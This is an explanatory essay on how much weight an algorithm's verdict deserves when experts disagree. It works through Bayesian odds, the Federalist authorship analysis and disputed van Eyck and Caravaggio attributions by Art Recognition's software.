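# Weighing an algorithm's verdict when human experts disagree

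## What it means to weigh a machine's verdict when experts disagree

Art historians have argued for decades over whether Jan van Eyck painted two nearly identical panels of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata, one now in Turin and the other in Philadelphia. According to Infobae's *Polémica en torno a dos obras Jan van Eyck* (2026), the Swiss company Art Recognition ran its attribution software on both and announced that he had painted neither, with 91% certainty for the Philadelphia panel and 86% for the Turin one. The van Eyck specialist Maximiliaan Martens rejected that conclusion.

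Experts also disagree about how to classify marks on fossil bones, DNA mixtures, liver biopsies and mammograms, and somebody brings in an algorithm, either as a further opinion or to settle the dispute. How much weight its output should get depends on the evidence, and can be worked out fairly exactly once a few quantities are known. The people who read the output may give it much more or much less weight than that.

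### Terms

A contested case is an item that qualified specialists classify differently. To measure the accuracy of a person or a machine, a researcher needs a reference standard, an answer treated as true. For a suspicious mammogram, that standard can be a biopsy or a panel's majority vote. The biopsy is a much better standard because it examines tissue the radiologist never saw, while the vote is more opinion of the kind being tested. For old paintings, the standard is usually opinion. Carina Popovici, Art Recognition's chief executive, told The Art Newspaper in *A question of attribution* (2023) that her company checks its training images against sources such as catalogues raisonnés, the scholarly inventories of an artist's accepted works.

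For a yes-or-no question, sensitivity is the share of true positives that a test catches and specificity is the share of true negatives that it clears. A single accuracy figure blends them in proportions that depend on the test collection. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, tested a Rembrandt classifier on 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by other artists, as Pace (2026), in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*, reports. A program that answered "not Rembrandt" every time would be right on 77% of that collection and would have a sensitivity of zero. (The real classifier came close to 96%.)

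A program is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it turns out to be right. About 80% of the paintings that such a program scores at 80% are genuine. eWeek's *AI Declares £71,000 ‘Copy’ a Genuine Caravaggio* quotes Popovici as saying of a disputed Caravaggio, "Everything over 80% is very high." Whether such a score is high depends on how often earlier paintings with similar scores turned out to be genuine, and a score between 0 and 100 need not be a probability.

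Two judges have independent errors when a mistake by one on an item does not make a mistake by the other on that item more likely. Overreliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own evidence. Specialists can instead underrely on advice. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an experiment by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which 70 experts relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did, and heavily discounted advice from any source. Overreliance and underreliance describe single decisions in hindsight. Someone who rejects a correct output from a poor algorithm has underrelied on it but may still have reasoned well, so judging fairly how people weigh advice requires looking at many decisions.

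### From an output to a probability

The likelihood ratio of an output is how many times more probable that output is if one answer is true than if the rival answer is true. For a "yes" it equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. It acts on odds, which are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds reflect everything known before the algorithm ran, including the documents, laboratory tests and specialists' opinions. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true, its "yes" is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 times as probable when the true answer is yes as when it is no. People who agree entirely about the algorithm can still disagree about the object because they began with different odds. Someone who began at even odds moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. Someone who began at 1 to 4 (a probability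 of 20%) moves to 9 to 4, or 69%, and someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour ends at 97%.

An algorithm's "yes" and "no" can also differ in strength as evidence. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only about 3.2, while a "no" divides them by 14. Such an algorithm is good for ruling things out but mediocre for ruling them in, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

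A percentage on a certificate also has to be combined with the other evidence. Suppose a program's scores are well calibrated on a test collection in which half the paintings are genuine. A score of 86% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 86/14, or about 6. A curator whose other evidence put the odds that a painting is genuine at 1 to 4 should raise the probability to about 61%. Taking 86% as the final answer would ignore that other evidence.

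### Overall accuracy and accuracy on contested cases

All of this assumes that the likelihood ratio fits the item being judged. Published accuracy figures mostly come from collections with few or no contested cases, and accuracy on contested cases can be very different. Suppose an algorithm classifies 1,000 items. It is right on 93% of the 900 easy ones and 65% of the 100 contested ones, whether the true answer is yes or no. It gets 837 + 65 = 902 items right, so its maker can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But the likelihood ratio for a contested item is 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. If the odds of yes are 1 to 4 beforehand, a yes verdict raises the probability of yes to 32%. A reader who used the advertised figure would get 69% and conclude that the answer is probably yes, when the evidence still favours no by about two to one.

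Overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the contested items. An algorithm could reach the same 902 correct answers by getting all 900 easy items and only two of the 100 contested ones right, or by getting all 100 contested items and 802 of the easy ones right.

There is reason to expect lower accuracy on contested items, because whatever makes an item hard for specialists often makes it hard for software too. Martens pointed out that the Philadelphia panel is on parchment glued to wood, a different surface from van Eyck's usual ground, that both panels have been damaged and retouched, and that van Eyck worked with assistants. The first two are cases of domain shift, where an algorithm is applied to material that differs from what it was tested on. The third is a more serious problem, because a yes-or-no answer may not fit a picture by several hands. A similar problem arose with the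 *Madonna della Rosa*, long disputed between Raphael and his workshop. A method with a reported accuracy of 98% on Raphael gave "not conclusive" results for the painting as a whole, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Detected a Mysterious Detail Hidden in a Famous Raphael Masterpiece*, though it returned separate verdicts on the faces.

Test design can widen the gap between a model's reported accuracy and its accuracy on disputed works. *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* (Holland, 2026) reports that Art Recognition trains its models on undisputed or widely accepted works, together with forgeries, copies and imitations. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.8% accuracy for cases in which the model was highly confident. That figure is sensible to publish, but it applies to a disputed portrait only if the model is highly confident about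 that portrait too.

The direct remedy would be to test algorithms on items that were once contested and that later evidence settled. Holland gives the example of a long-disputed van Gogh in Oslo, which Art Recognition rated 97% likely to be genuine. More conventional research later supported that result. But a single success is weak evidence. An algorithm that is right on 90% of contested cases is only about 1.4 times as likely to get one right as an algorithm that is right on 65%. Ten successes in a row would be about 26 times as likely from the better algorithm, provided that nobody had picked the ten because they were successes.

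### Goldman's problem

Most people who must act on such a verdict, like a museum trustee, a juror or a patient, cannot judge the object themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. A scientist can check a colleague's claims against her own knowledge of the subject, but a novice has no such knowledge, or none he trusts, so he needs evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman listed five kinds: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

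Arguments give a novice only limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot check them. He can still notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some standing, and infer that the first side probably knows more. A bare score gives him no such evidence. Its makers can argue for it, but their skill in debate is evidence about them and only loosely about the output on this item. The novice can face the same problem when machines disagree, as systems from Bradford University and Art Recognition did over a painting called the de Brécy Tondo. Art Recognition's *Raphael* attributes the discrepancy to design, arguing that the Bradford system compares faces and was not built to authenticate art. A layperson can follow that argument, but it comes from one of the two rivals, and even if it is correct, it does not establish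 that Art Recognition's own system is reliable.

Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An algorithm has no stake in the answer, but the people who build it, commission the test and decide whether to publish the result may have one. According to CODART, which covers Dutch and Flemish art in museums, a work by Rubens himself costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as a workshop copy.

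Independent review can do for an algorithm what credentials do for a human expert. Martens objected that no serious peer-reviewed paper explained Art Recognition's method; Popovici replied that she had published three papers on the company's methods and was preparing another. A layperson might also ask a chatbot which source to trust, but there is some reason for caution. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models bet on either a human expert or an algorithm after seeing evidence of how well each performed. In 35 of 48 combinations of task and model, they were significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. Most would have delegated to an algorithm even when it did worse than the human.

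Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. One objection is that someone who cannot judge the present question could not judge the past ones either. He answers that a claim only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day can see whether the forecaster was right. Algorithms are easier to check this way than people, because a laboratory can run a program on a thousand old cases and publish the result, whereas a juror cannot re-examine an expert witness on them. This advantage holds only where the true answers are known, and in contested cases they often are not. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, is more pessimistic than Goldman and recommends giving the problem up. That seems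 too strong for algorithms, since somebody could compile at least some of the missing track records.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman's analysis is most exact about agreement among experts. Suppose one expert endorses a claim and then a second does too. The second endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability that the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. For a disciple who always repeats his teacher, this ratio is 1/1. For a disciple who repeats his teacher 80% of the time, whether or not the teacher is right, it is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. In both cases the extra opinion adds nothing, however accurate the disciple is and however many disciples there are.

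In an invented example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the first expert's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings the probability to 50%. If a second expert who is equally good and whose errors are independent agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and the probability rises to 80%. If the second expert instead tends to agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%. Treating this second expert as independent would be correlation neglect, the error of counting two opinions as separate evidence when both rest on the same information.

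An algorithm that learned from specialists' labels is only partly independent of them. For the van Eyck project, Popovici said she consulted the scholar Till-Holger Borchert, who helped build the dataset. Tomorrow's World Today's *New Analysis Challenges Authenticity of Two Van Eyck Paintings* reports that Borchert has since said the results support the theory that the two panels came from van Eyck's workshop. His opinion and the software's output are not fully separate pieces of evidence, although the software can pick up regularities that nobody pointed out to it. If the list of accepted van Eycks contains a mistake, both may reflect it.

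Shared errors can also arise without shared training, because some items are hard for everyone. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which people and an AI made largely the same types of mistakes, which limited how much the AI's confidence information could improve their joint decisions. An evaluator can measure this overlap by taking the items that specialists got wrong and counting how many the algorithm also got wrong. Developers seldom advertise that number, though it may matter more than accuracy for contested cases.

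### One more opinion, the deciding vote, or a replacement

How much this matters depends on how people use the machine. If they treat its output as one more opinion, they multiply it in with the other evidence, giving it less weight the more it overlaps with the opinions they already have. Formulas for combining several votes refine this calculation. A weak algorithm does little harm in this role as long as people know it is weak.

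Casting the deciding vote is a more demanding role. When two equally reliable specialists disagree, their opinions cancel out (ratios of 4 and 1/4, for instance, multiply to 1), so only the machine's output is left to settle the case. The machine is also used only on items that have already split the specialists, so its record on easy items is irrelevant. In medicine this step is usually called arbitration, and another person or a panel normally performs it.

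If the algorithm replaces the panel, it handles every item, so its overall accuracy matters again. The same algorithm can be worth using in one role but not the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a panel's majority would be right on 98% of the 900 easy items above and 60% of the 100 contested ones, for a total of 942. Replacing the panel with the algorithm would lose 40 correct answers. Keeping the panel for the easy items and using the algorithm to settle the contested ones would gain five.

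A machine that is more accurate than experts overall may still be a bad replacement for them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency physicians deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. To test whether the physicians knew something the score missed, the researchers paired patients with nearly identical recorded data and repeatedly swapped the physicians' decisions at random within the pairs. If the physicians had used only the recorded data, their real decisions should have matched the outcomes about as well as the shuffled ones. The real decisions matched better, which is strong evidence that the physicians used information outside the score's inputs, such as what a patient said in conversation. A hospital that relied on the score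 alone would lose that information. The test does not show how to combine the physicians' information with the score, and Alur and colleagues describe passing it as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together than either does alone.

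## Who wrote the disputed Federalist papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the 85 essays of *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution, and signed all of them "Publius". Hamilton and Madison each later claimed to have written the same twelve, Nos. 49 to 58, 62 and 63. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace (1963) concluded that Madison wrote all twelve. They published the full analysis as a book the next year. Their conclusion has held up well, but the case was unusually favourable to statistical analysis.

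### The rival lists

Shortly before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Hamilton left a list of the essays' authors in the bookshelf of a fellow lawyer, Egbert Benson. Madison published his own list in 1818, claiming 29 essays. Mosteller and Wallace suggest that both men were slow to claim authorship because the essays sometimes contradicted political positions they took later.

Hamilton and Madison both made mistakes in listing who wrote which paper. Hamilton's Benson list, as reproduced in *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025), gives No. 54 to Jay and No. 64 to Hamilton, although historians agree that Jay wrote No. 64. Madison claimed No. 17 in one of his four lists and conceded it to Hamilton in the other three, according to Liberty Fund's *Hamilton & the Federalist*.

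Between 1885 and 1900 Henry Cabot Lodge and Paul Leicester Ford attacked Madison's claim to the twelve essays while Edward Bourne defended it. Adair decided for Madison in *The Authorship of the Disputed Federalist Papers* (1944), and Rakove and Sheehan write in *The Cambridge Companion to The Federalist* that nearly every scholar since has agreed. But Mosteller and Wallace pointed out that the historical evidence in their day was much the same as what Lodge and Ford had used to reach the opposite view. The editors of three recent editions had also been less sure about Nos. 62 and 63 than about the other ten, so a new kind of evidence could still be useful.

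### From word counts to odds

Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague, Frederick Williams, measured sentence lengths in the undisputed essays and got averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

Individual words worked better, as long as their frequency did not depend on the subject. Both men used "war" often when discussing armies and rarely when discussing elections, so "war" is a poor clue to authorship. Function words such as "upon", "by", "to" and "also" appear at fairly steady rates whatever the topic. Mosteller and Wallace started with 165 candidate words, mostly of this kind, and cut them to 30. They measured each man's rates in about 94,000 words of undisputed Hamilton and 114,000 of undisputed Madison. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

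To turn a count into evidence they needed a model of how counts vary. The simplest is the Poisson distribution, which applies if a writer uses a word at a constant average rate and one use does not affect the next. If Hamilton's rate is h per thousand words and Madison's is m, and the word appears x times in an essay of w thousand words, then

likelihood ratio for Hamilton = (h / m)^x × e^(−w(h − m))

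For "upon" in a 2,000-word essay, h / m is 18 and the second factor is e^(−5.67), or about 1/289. An essay with no "upon" therefore favours Madison by 289 to 1. Each appearance multiplies the ratio by 18 in Hamilton's favour, so one "upon" still favours Madison by 16 to 1, two favour neither man much, and three favour Hamilton by 20 to 1.

These figures are too strong, for two reasons that Mosteller and Wallace took seriously. The first is that when someone picks words because the two men's rates look different, part of the difference is usually luck. "Also" appeared 26 times in the Hamilton text and 80 times in the Madison text, or 0.28 and 0.70 times per thousand words. Mosteller and Wallace checked how much the two men differed on 90 words that nobody had picked for showing a difference, then moved these estimates closer together, to 0.31 and 0.67. If a 2,000-word essay contains "also"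 four times, this correction cuts the ratio in Madison's favour from about 18 to about 11.

The other problem is that a writer may use a word heavily in one essay and hardly at all in the next. Mosteller and Wallace therefore also used the negative binomial distribution, which allows a word's rate to vary between essays. This sometimes made a large difference. In No. 39, which is certainly Madison's, the word "according" appears unusually often. The odds in favour of Madison from that word alone are almost 14,000 to 1 under the Poisson model, but 12 to 1 under the negative binomial.

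They then multiplied the ratios for all 30 words as if the words were independent, and later corrected for the slight dependence between them. As a check, they ran the calculation on 48 pieces by Hamilton and 50 by Madison. Under one standard version of the negative binomial model, the odds favoured the correct author for all 98 pieces.

That check is somewhat lenient because it used the same pieces that had supplied the rates. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, Mosteller and Wallace avoided this problem by choosing and weighting 20 words using about half of the known pieces, then scoring the other half. Hamilton's and Madison's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart in the first half and 4.5 in the second, which gives some idea of how much better a method can look when tested on its own training material. Even so, every Hamilton piece in the second half scored higher than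 every Madison piece.

### How far to believe the odds

The odds favored Madison for all twelve disputed essays. They were highest for No. 51, at about 3 billion to 1, and lowest for No. 55, at about 330 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that their approximations exaggerated the logarithm of the odds by about 15%, and that correlation between words required a further cut of about 9%. They put the corrected odds for No. 55 at 80 to 1. The same corrections would reduce the odds for No. 51 to roughly 20 million to 1.

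They did not believe odds that large either. Their model assumes that one man or the other wrote each essay in his usual way and that nobody made a serious mistake in the calculations. They called violations of these assumptions "outrageous events" and wrote that, after allowing for them, "thousands to one may be still a bit extreme."

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one chance in a thousand that some such event has made the answer wrong. The odds for No. 55 hardly change, going from 80 to 1 down to 74 to 1. But the odds for No. 51 cannot exceed about 1,000 to 1, however many words anyone counts, so computed odds far above that add almost nothing to the reader's confidence.

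The work itself suggests that the numbers could change a lot. In a lecture reported in *Statistician Identifies Federalist Authors* (1959), Mosteller said Madison probably wrote ten of the twelve essays, was inclined to add No. 50, and thought No. 54 closer to Hamilton. The finished study favours Madison for No. 54 by over a million to 1. Editing also affects the odds. The newspaper version of No. 58 contains an "upon" that the book edition lacks, and restoring it cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, to roughly 4 million to 1.

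A historian should weigh the 80 to 1 odds for Madison on No. 55 against the odds they held before the analysis. One who had started at 10 to 1 for Hamilton ought to end at 8 to 1 for Madison. One who had started at 200 to 1 for Hamilton, perhaps because of a document, could accept the whole analysis and still favour Hamilton. For the other eleven essays, a document would have to be very strong evidence to justify still favouring Hamilton.

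### Later reanalyses

The case has since become a standard test for new methods. Rudman (2012) counted more than 100 researchers who had worked on it. *Authorship Attribution Using the Chaos Game Representation* (2018) cites five studies from 1994 to 2013 in support of Madison as the likely author of all twelve. *Authorship Analysis based on Data Compression* (2014) grouped texts by how well one helps to compress another, and this placed the disputed essays with Madison's. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) describes a method that selects distinguishing words automatically. Jeong and Rockova report that this method also attributes all twelve to Madison.

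This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the words or distributions that Mosteller and Wallace chose. It is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent confirmations would be, though, because the later researchers mostly learned the two styles from the same undisputed essays.

Newer software has not always done better. Jeong and Rockova separated Hamilton's essays from Madison's most clearly with a small statistical model of function words, which attributed every disputed essay to Madison. They also tried embeddings, the lists of numbers a large language model uses to represent a text. With embeddings from GPT, Nos. 49, 51 and 63 still leaned towards Madison but fell in a range where the two men's known essays overlapped. No. 51 had been Mosteller and Wallace's strongest result. Jeong and Rockova also asked ChatGPT who wrote No. 52 and got contradictory answers.

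Most of the dissent about single essays concerns No. 55. A campaign group's web page, *The Authorship of Federalist 55*, collects several examples. A simplified analysis in Mosteller and Wallace's own book favours Hamilton for it by 10 to 1. Holmes and Forsyth (1995) found Nos. 55 and 63 closer to Hamilton when they used 49 marker words, but not when they used 30. Miranda-García and Calle-Martín (2011) also found No. 55 closer to Hamilton. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) placed Nos. 55 and 62 in a group with 43 known Hamilton essays. That last result is weaker evidence against Madison than it sounds, because none of his known essays appeared in any group, so the two had no Madison group to join.

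The disagreement over No. 55 is to be expected. Mosteller and Wallace found that the essay contains few of the marker words and that its common words gave no information, so small changes in method can change the result. It seems reasonable to treat Madison as the probable author and to put less weight on the odds of 80 to 1.

Joint authorship is a more serious objection, because a model with two possible answers cannot return "both". Rudman argues that many of the twelve essays, perhaps all, were collaborations. *The Authorship of Federalist 55* reaches a similar view by comparing No. 55 with Nos. 18 to 20, which Hamilton listed as joint work. It concludes that No. 55 must contain even more Hamilton, because the odds for Madison are lower on No. 55 than on those three taken together. This does not follow, because an essay with few informative words will get low odds whoever wrote it.

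The results for the joint essays raise a difficulty. The model's odds for Madison on Nos. 18 and 19 are tens of thousands to 1 or more. If Hamilton did contribute to those essays, he could also have contributed to disputed essays with high odds for Madison. Mosteller and Wallace considered whether Hamilton drafted the disputed essays and Madison revised them, and answered that Madison would have had to rewrite enormously to bring so many word rates into line with his own. That is a good argument against Hamilton being the main author, but it does not rule out his having written a few paragraphs.

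Rudman also criticises the texts Mosteller and Wallace used. They did not work from the newspaper versions, some of the outside essays they used for Madison's style date from about twenty years later, and some, he says, are not by Madison at all. He adds that none of the more than 90 studies he examined gives enough detail to be reproduced exactly. *Fixing the Federalist*, by Levitan and Argamon, addresses the problem of editions and is one of the five studies cited above in Madison's favour. Bad texts could certainly distort the size of the odds, but they seem less likely to push all twelve essays towards the same man while leaving Hamilton's known essays correctly attributed.

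Historians needed little persuading by then. Rakove and Sheehan credit Adair with resolving the matter and say that the statistical work "further vindicated" him. That work probably contributed most on Nos. 62 and 63, where historians had been least sure and the word counts provided very strong evidence.

### What to look for in later claims

Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, his introduction to a reissue of the book, considers most uses of authorship techniques too uncertain for broad use in court. The Federalist result deserves more confidence than that because of conditions that many disputes lack. When someone claims that an algorithm has settled a dispute, these are the conditions to check:

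- There are few possible answers, and the true one is among them. Nobody seriously proposed a fourth writer, and Jay's share was not in doubt. With an old painting, by contrast, the alternatives include pupils, copyists and forgers whose names nobody knows. If "both" is a live possibility, the program should be able to say so.
- Every candidate left plenty of undisputed work of the same kind. Hamilton and Madison both left political essays from the same years. Even here the supply was less varied than it looks, since 20 of the 50 Madison pieces were slices of a single long pamphlet.
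- The developers tested the method on items with known answers that they had not used to build it, and reported the errors for each possible answer.
- They chose what to measure before looking at the disputed item, and the answer survives other reasonable choices.
- The reason for the dispute has little to do with what the algorithm measures. People argued about these twelve essays because two politicians left conflicting lists. Nothing about the prose made them harder to classify than the rest, so accuracy on the undisputed essays was a fair guide.
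- Evidence of another kind points the same way. Adair relied on history and, as Smyth, in *The Federalist*, notes, on the essays' philosophical content, which Mosteller and Wallace had tried to exclude. He did tell them that "while" and "whilst" separated the two authors, but they could check that on undisputed texts.

An algorithm has not settled anything, whatever percentage it reports, without a short list of possible answers, comparable undisputed work and a proper test. Independent support is harder to require, because if it were conclusive nobody would need the algorithm, but it can still be useful when it covers only some of the contested items. Historians were already fairly confident that Madison wrote Nos. 49 to 58, and the word counts supported that attribution for all ten, though only weakly for No. 55. This agreement provided some evidence that the method worked on contested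 essays before anyone had to rely on it for Nos. 62 and 63. A method biased towards Madison would have got the same ten right, but it would have failed on Hamilton's 48 known pieces.

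## Old master paintings and the percentages given by attribution software

An old master may have left few paintings to compare with a disputed one, whereas Hamilton and Madison both left plenty of undisputed prose. Fewer than 70 paintings by Caravaggio, who died in 1610, are known, according to Infobae's *Aparecieron dos Caravaggio* (2026). In September 2025 Art Recognition, the company that tested the van Eyck panels, announced an 85.7% probability that Caravaggio had painted a picture most specialists regard as a copy.

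### Three Lute Players

The picture is one of three versions of *The Lute Player*, in which a young musician in white plays behind a table. The State Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg owns one, and hardly anyone disputes that it is by Caravaggio. The Wildenstein Collection owns another, which hung at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York between 1990 and 2013. The third belonged to Badminton House in Gloucestershire. The Hermitage and Badminton pictures have flowers on the table, while the Wildenstein picture has musical instruments there instead.

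According to Holland, art historians have long broadly agreed that Caravaggio painted the Hermitage and Wildenstein versions and that the Badminton one is a copy. The best-known defender of this view is Keith Christiansen, former head of European paintings at the Metropolitan Museum. Hyperallergic's *AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts* reports that he called the Wildenstein picture's authorship and provenance "beyond any doubt" in a 1990 exhibition catalogue. In 2007 he wrote to a co-owner of the Badminton picture that no modern scholar would ever entertain the idea that Caravaggio had painted it.

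Caravaggio seems to have painted the subject twice. *Music and Painting in Cardinal del Monte's Household* (1991) assigns one version to his patron, Cardinal Francesco Maria del Monte, and another to Del Monte's neighbour Vincenzo Giustiniani. Giustiniani's is now in the Hermitage, so the argument is mostly about what happened to Del Monte's. The documents don't settle this, because a list from the 1628 sale of Del Monte's collection, quoted by About Art Online, mentions only a young player by Caravaggio.

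Sotheby's sold the Badminton picture for £750 in 1969 as a copy "after Caravaggio", and for £71,000 in 2001 as "circle of Caravaggio". Its 2001 catalogue suggested that the painter was Carlo Magnone, who in 1642 was on record as having copied Del Monte's picture. (This sits awkwardly with the idea that the Wildenstein picture was Del Monte's, because a faithful copy of that one would have instruments on the table.)

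Clovis Whitfield, a British art historian and dealer, bought the picture in 2001 with the collector Alfred Bader. His case rests partly on a 1642 biography by the painter Giovanni Baglione, who described a carafe of flowers in Del Monte's *Lute Player* with a window reflected in the water and dew on the petals. In *Between Hermitage and Badminton, the story of the Lute Player*, Whitfield finds these details in his own picture but not in the Hermitage one, which he considers unfinished. He also argues that the Barberini family bought Del Monte's picture in 1628 and kept it until the third Duke of Beaufort acquired it on his Grand Tour in 1726–27, and that an imitation then took its place in the family's collection. David Van Edwards, a leading lute maker, says the instrument in the Wildenstein picture has many faults that the other two lack.

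Baglione's description gives the Badminton version less support than it seems to, since a good copy of Del Monte's picture would also have dew and a reflected window. It is stronger evidence against the Wildenstein version than for the Badminton one. The Barberini provenance would be much better evidence if it proved correct, because it concerns the object itself.

The results from Art Recognition's software matched Whitfield's view of both pictures. Popovici, the company's chief executive, described the Wildenstein result as negative. The company's later page, *Caravaggio's Lute Player*, gave that result as 38% and stated flatly that the picture is a later copy by another painter.

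The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy is a work of Caravaggio* (2025) quotes Whitfield as saying that the result "knocks Mr Christiansen off his perch". Christiansen declined to comment for that article, but Kallir's *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (2026) reports that he disputed both conclusions. Sotheby's told Hyperallergic that it saw no reason to question its 2001 cataloguing or to doubt the Wildenstein picture. No museum or auction house appears to have changed an attribution since.

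Art Recognition calls its analysis a "tie breaker" for experts who cannot agree, but it is unclear whether experts were evenly divided over the Badminton picture. Noah Charney, an art historian who advises the company, told Leeman in *Noah Charney on AI art authentication and 85.7% Caravaggio* that one influential American scholar rejects the picture while many others accept it. Holland reports nearly the reverse. If Holland is right, the software's result contradicts most experts, and accepting it requires much stronger evidence than breaking a tie would.

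### How the software scores a picture

Art Recognition uses convolutional neural networks, which slide small numerical filters over an image and combine the responses, layer by layer, into a score. In training, developers give the network images labelled "authentic" or "not authentic", and an algorithm adjusts the filters to bring the scores closer to the labels.

For each artist, the company builds new sets of works to accept and works to reject. The rejected works can include copies, forgeries, pictures by followers and AI-generated imitations. Developers flip and rotate the images, vary their lighting and cut them into square patches. Small patches may help the network learn brushwork, while larger views may help with composition or colour. Training takes up to a week, and analysing one painting takes another day or two. Popovici told Holland that the company can only speculate about how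 a model reaches its conclusions.

According to Holland, the Caravaggio model learned to recognise features such as shapes, colour palettes and compositional structures. A copyist deliberately reproduces all of these. The Badminton picture also has nearly the same composition as the Hermitage one, which was presumably among the accepted works used in training. If so, part of the Badminton picture's high score may reflect its closeness to that training image, and part of the Wildenstein picture's low score may reflect its different table. The software also accepted the Hermitage version, but that result would be almost useless as a test if the network had been trained on it with the label "authentic".

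Art Recognition could check this by retraining the network without any *Lute Player* and scoring all three again. It could also score old copies of other Caravaggios whose originals were in the training set. If many of those copies scored above 80%, the 85.7% score would be very weak evidence.

The labels are also less certain than they look. Whitfield thinks another artist painted the flowers in the Hermitage picture, so by his own account the network's "undisputed" example is only partly by Caravaggio.

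### What 85.7% is a probability of

People have read these percentages in several ways. Busiakiewicz's sceptical blog post *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment* (2025) described the Badminton picture as "exactly 85.7% by the artist himself", as though the number were a share of the paint. Charney admits that the figure is easy to read this way and says that the company had to explain it to him too. The Batch's *Seeing Through Forgeries* called another of the company's scores an "accuracy", but accuracy describes a model's performance over many pictures, not its output for one.

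The network's score measures how strongly it assigns an image to one of its two categories. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* points out that neural networks can be highly confident and still poorly calibrated. The "not Caravaggio" category contains only the alternatives that the developers thought of and could find. A high score means that the photograph looks more like the accepted Caravaggios than like those alternatives, which may not include work by the actual painter of the Badminton picture.

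Art Recognition does claim calibration. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by the company and the Center for Art Law, defines a confidence score as "a calibrated prediction". But it suggests three performance measures, accuracy, precision (the share of pictures classed as authentic that really are) and recall (sensitivity), and none of them measures calibration. Two models that classified every picture identically would get the same results on all three, even if one gave the pictures it classed as authentic 99% and the other gave them 60%. To support the claim, a developer would have to take pictures kept out of training, group them by score, and publish how many in each group were genuine.

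The company's own rules of thumb are hard to reconcile with calibration. Charney told Leeman that anything from about 65% up is "a safe bet". If the scores were calibrated, 35% of pictures scoring 65% would not be genuine, so the bet is safe only if the score is not the probability that a picture is genuine. Charney's rule comes from a study of how undisputed works score, which can measure only sensitivity. If 95% of genuine works scored above 65% but 30% of good copies did too, a score in that range would multiply the odds that a picture is genuine rather than a good copy by only about 3.

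Caravaggio's small output makes all of this hard to check. Popovici advises in *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting* that a training set should typically include at least 100 images of authentic works, though the number varies by artist, and that a smaller one "should raise a red flag". Caravaggio's entire known output falls short of that, unless several photographs of one painting count separately. Cutting pictures into patches doesn't help much because, as Navigating.art notes, it produces more observations but no more independent works.

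If ten pictures kept out of training scored between 80% and 90% and nine were genuine, the software would look well calibrated. But with so few pictures, the true share of genuine works in that range could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. Testing calibration on copies good enough to fool somebody would be even harder, because the developer would need plenty of them.

Suppose, though, that the scores are calibrated on some test collection. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many pictures in that collection are genuine:

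likelihood ratio = odds implied by the score ÷ odds that a picture in the collection is genuine

A score of 85.7% implies odds of 6 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 6 if half the pictures in the analysis were genuine and 12 if one third were. Art Shortlist's *Could AI be rewriting centuries of art history?*, not a strong source, says the analysis used over 200 paintings by Caravaggio and his contemporaries, which would make the genuine share about a third at most. A scholar who had given the Badminton picture one chance in twenty should move to 24% with the first ratio or 39% with the second, and would still think it more likely a copy. Someone who began at even odds would end at 86% or 92%.

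The Wildenstein result is weaker. A score of 38% implies odds of about 0.6 to 1. If half the collection was genuine, a curator who had been 90% sure the picture was a Caravaggio should now be 85% sure. If only a third was genuine, 38% is higher than the starting rate, and the result slightly favours Caravaggio. The result does not come close to justifying the company's flat statement that the picture is a copy in either case.

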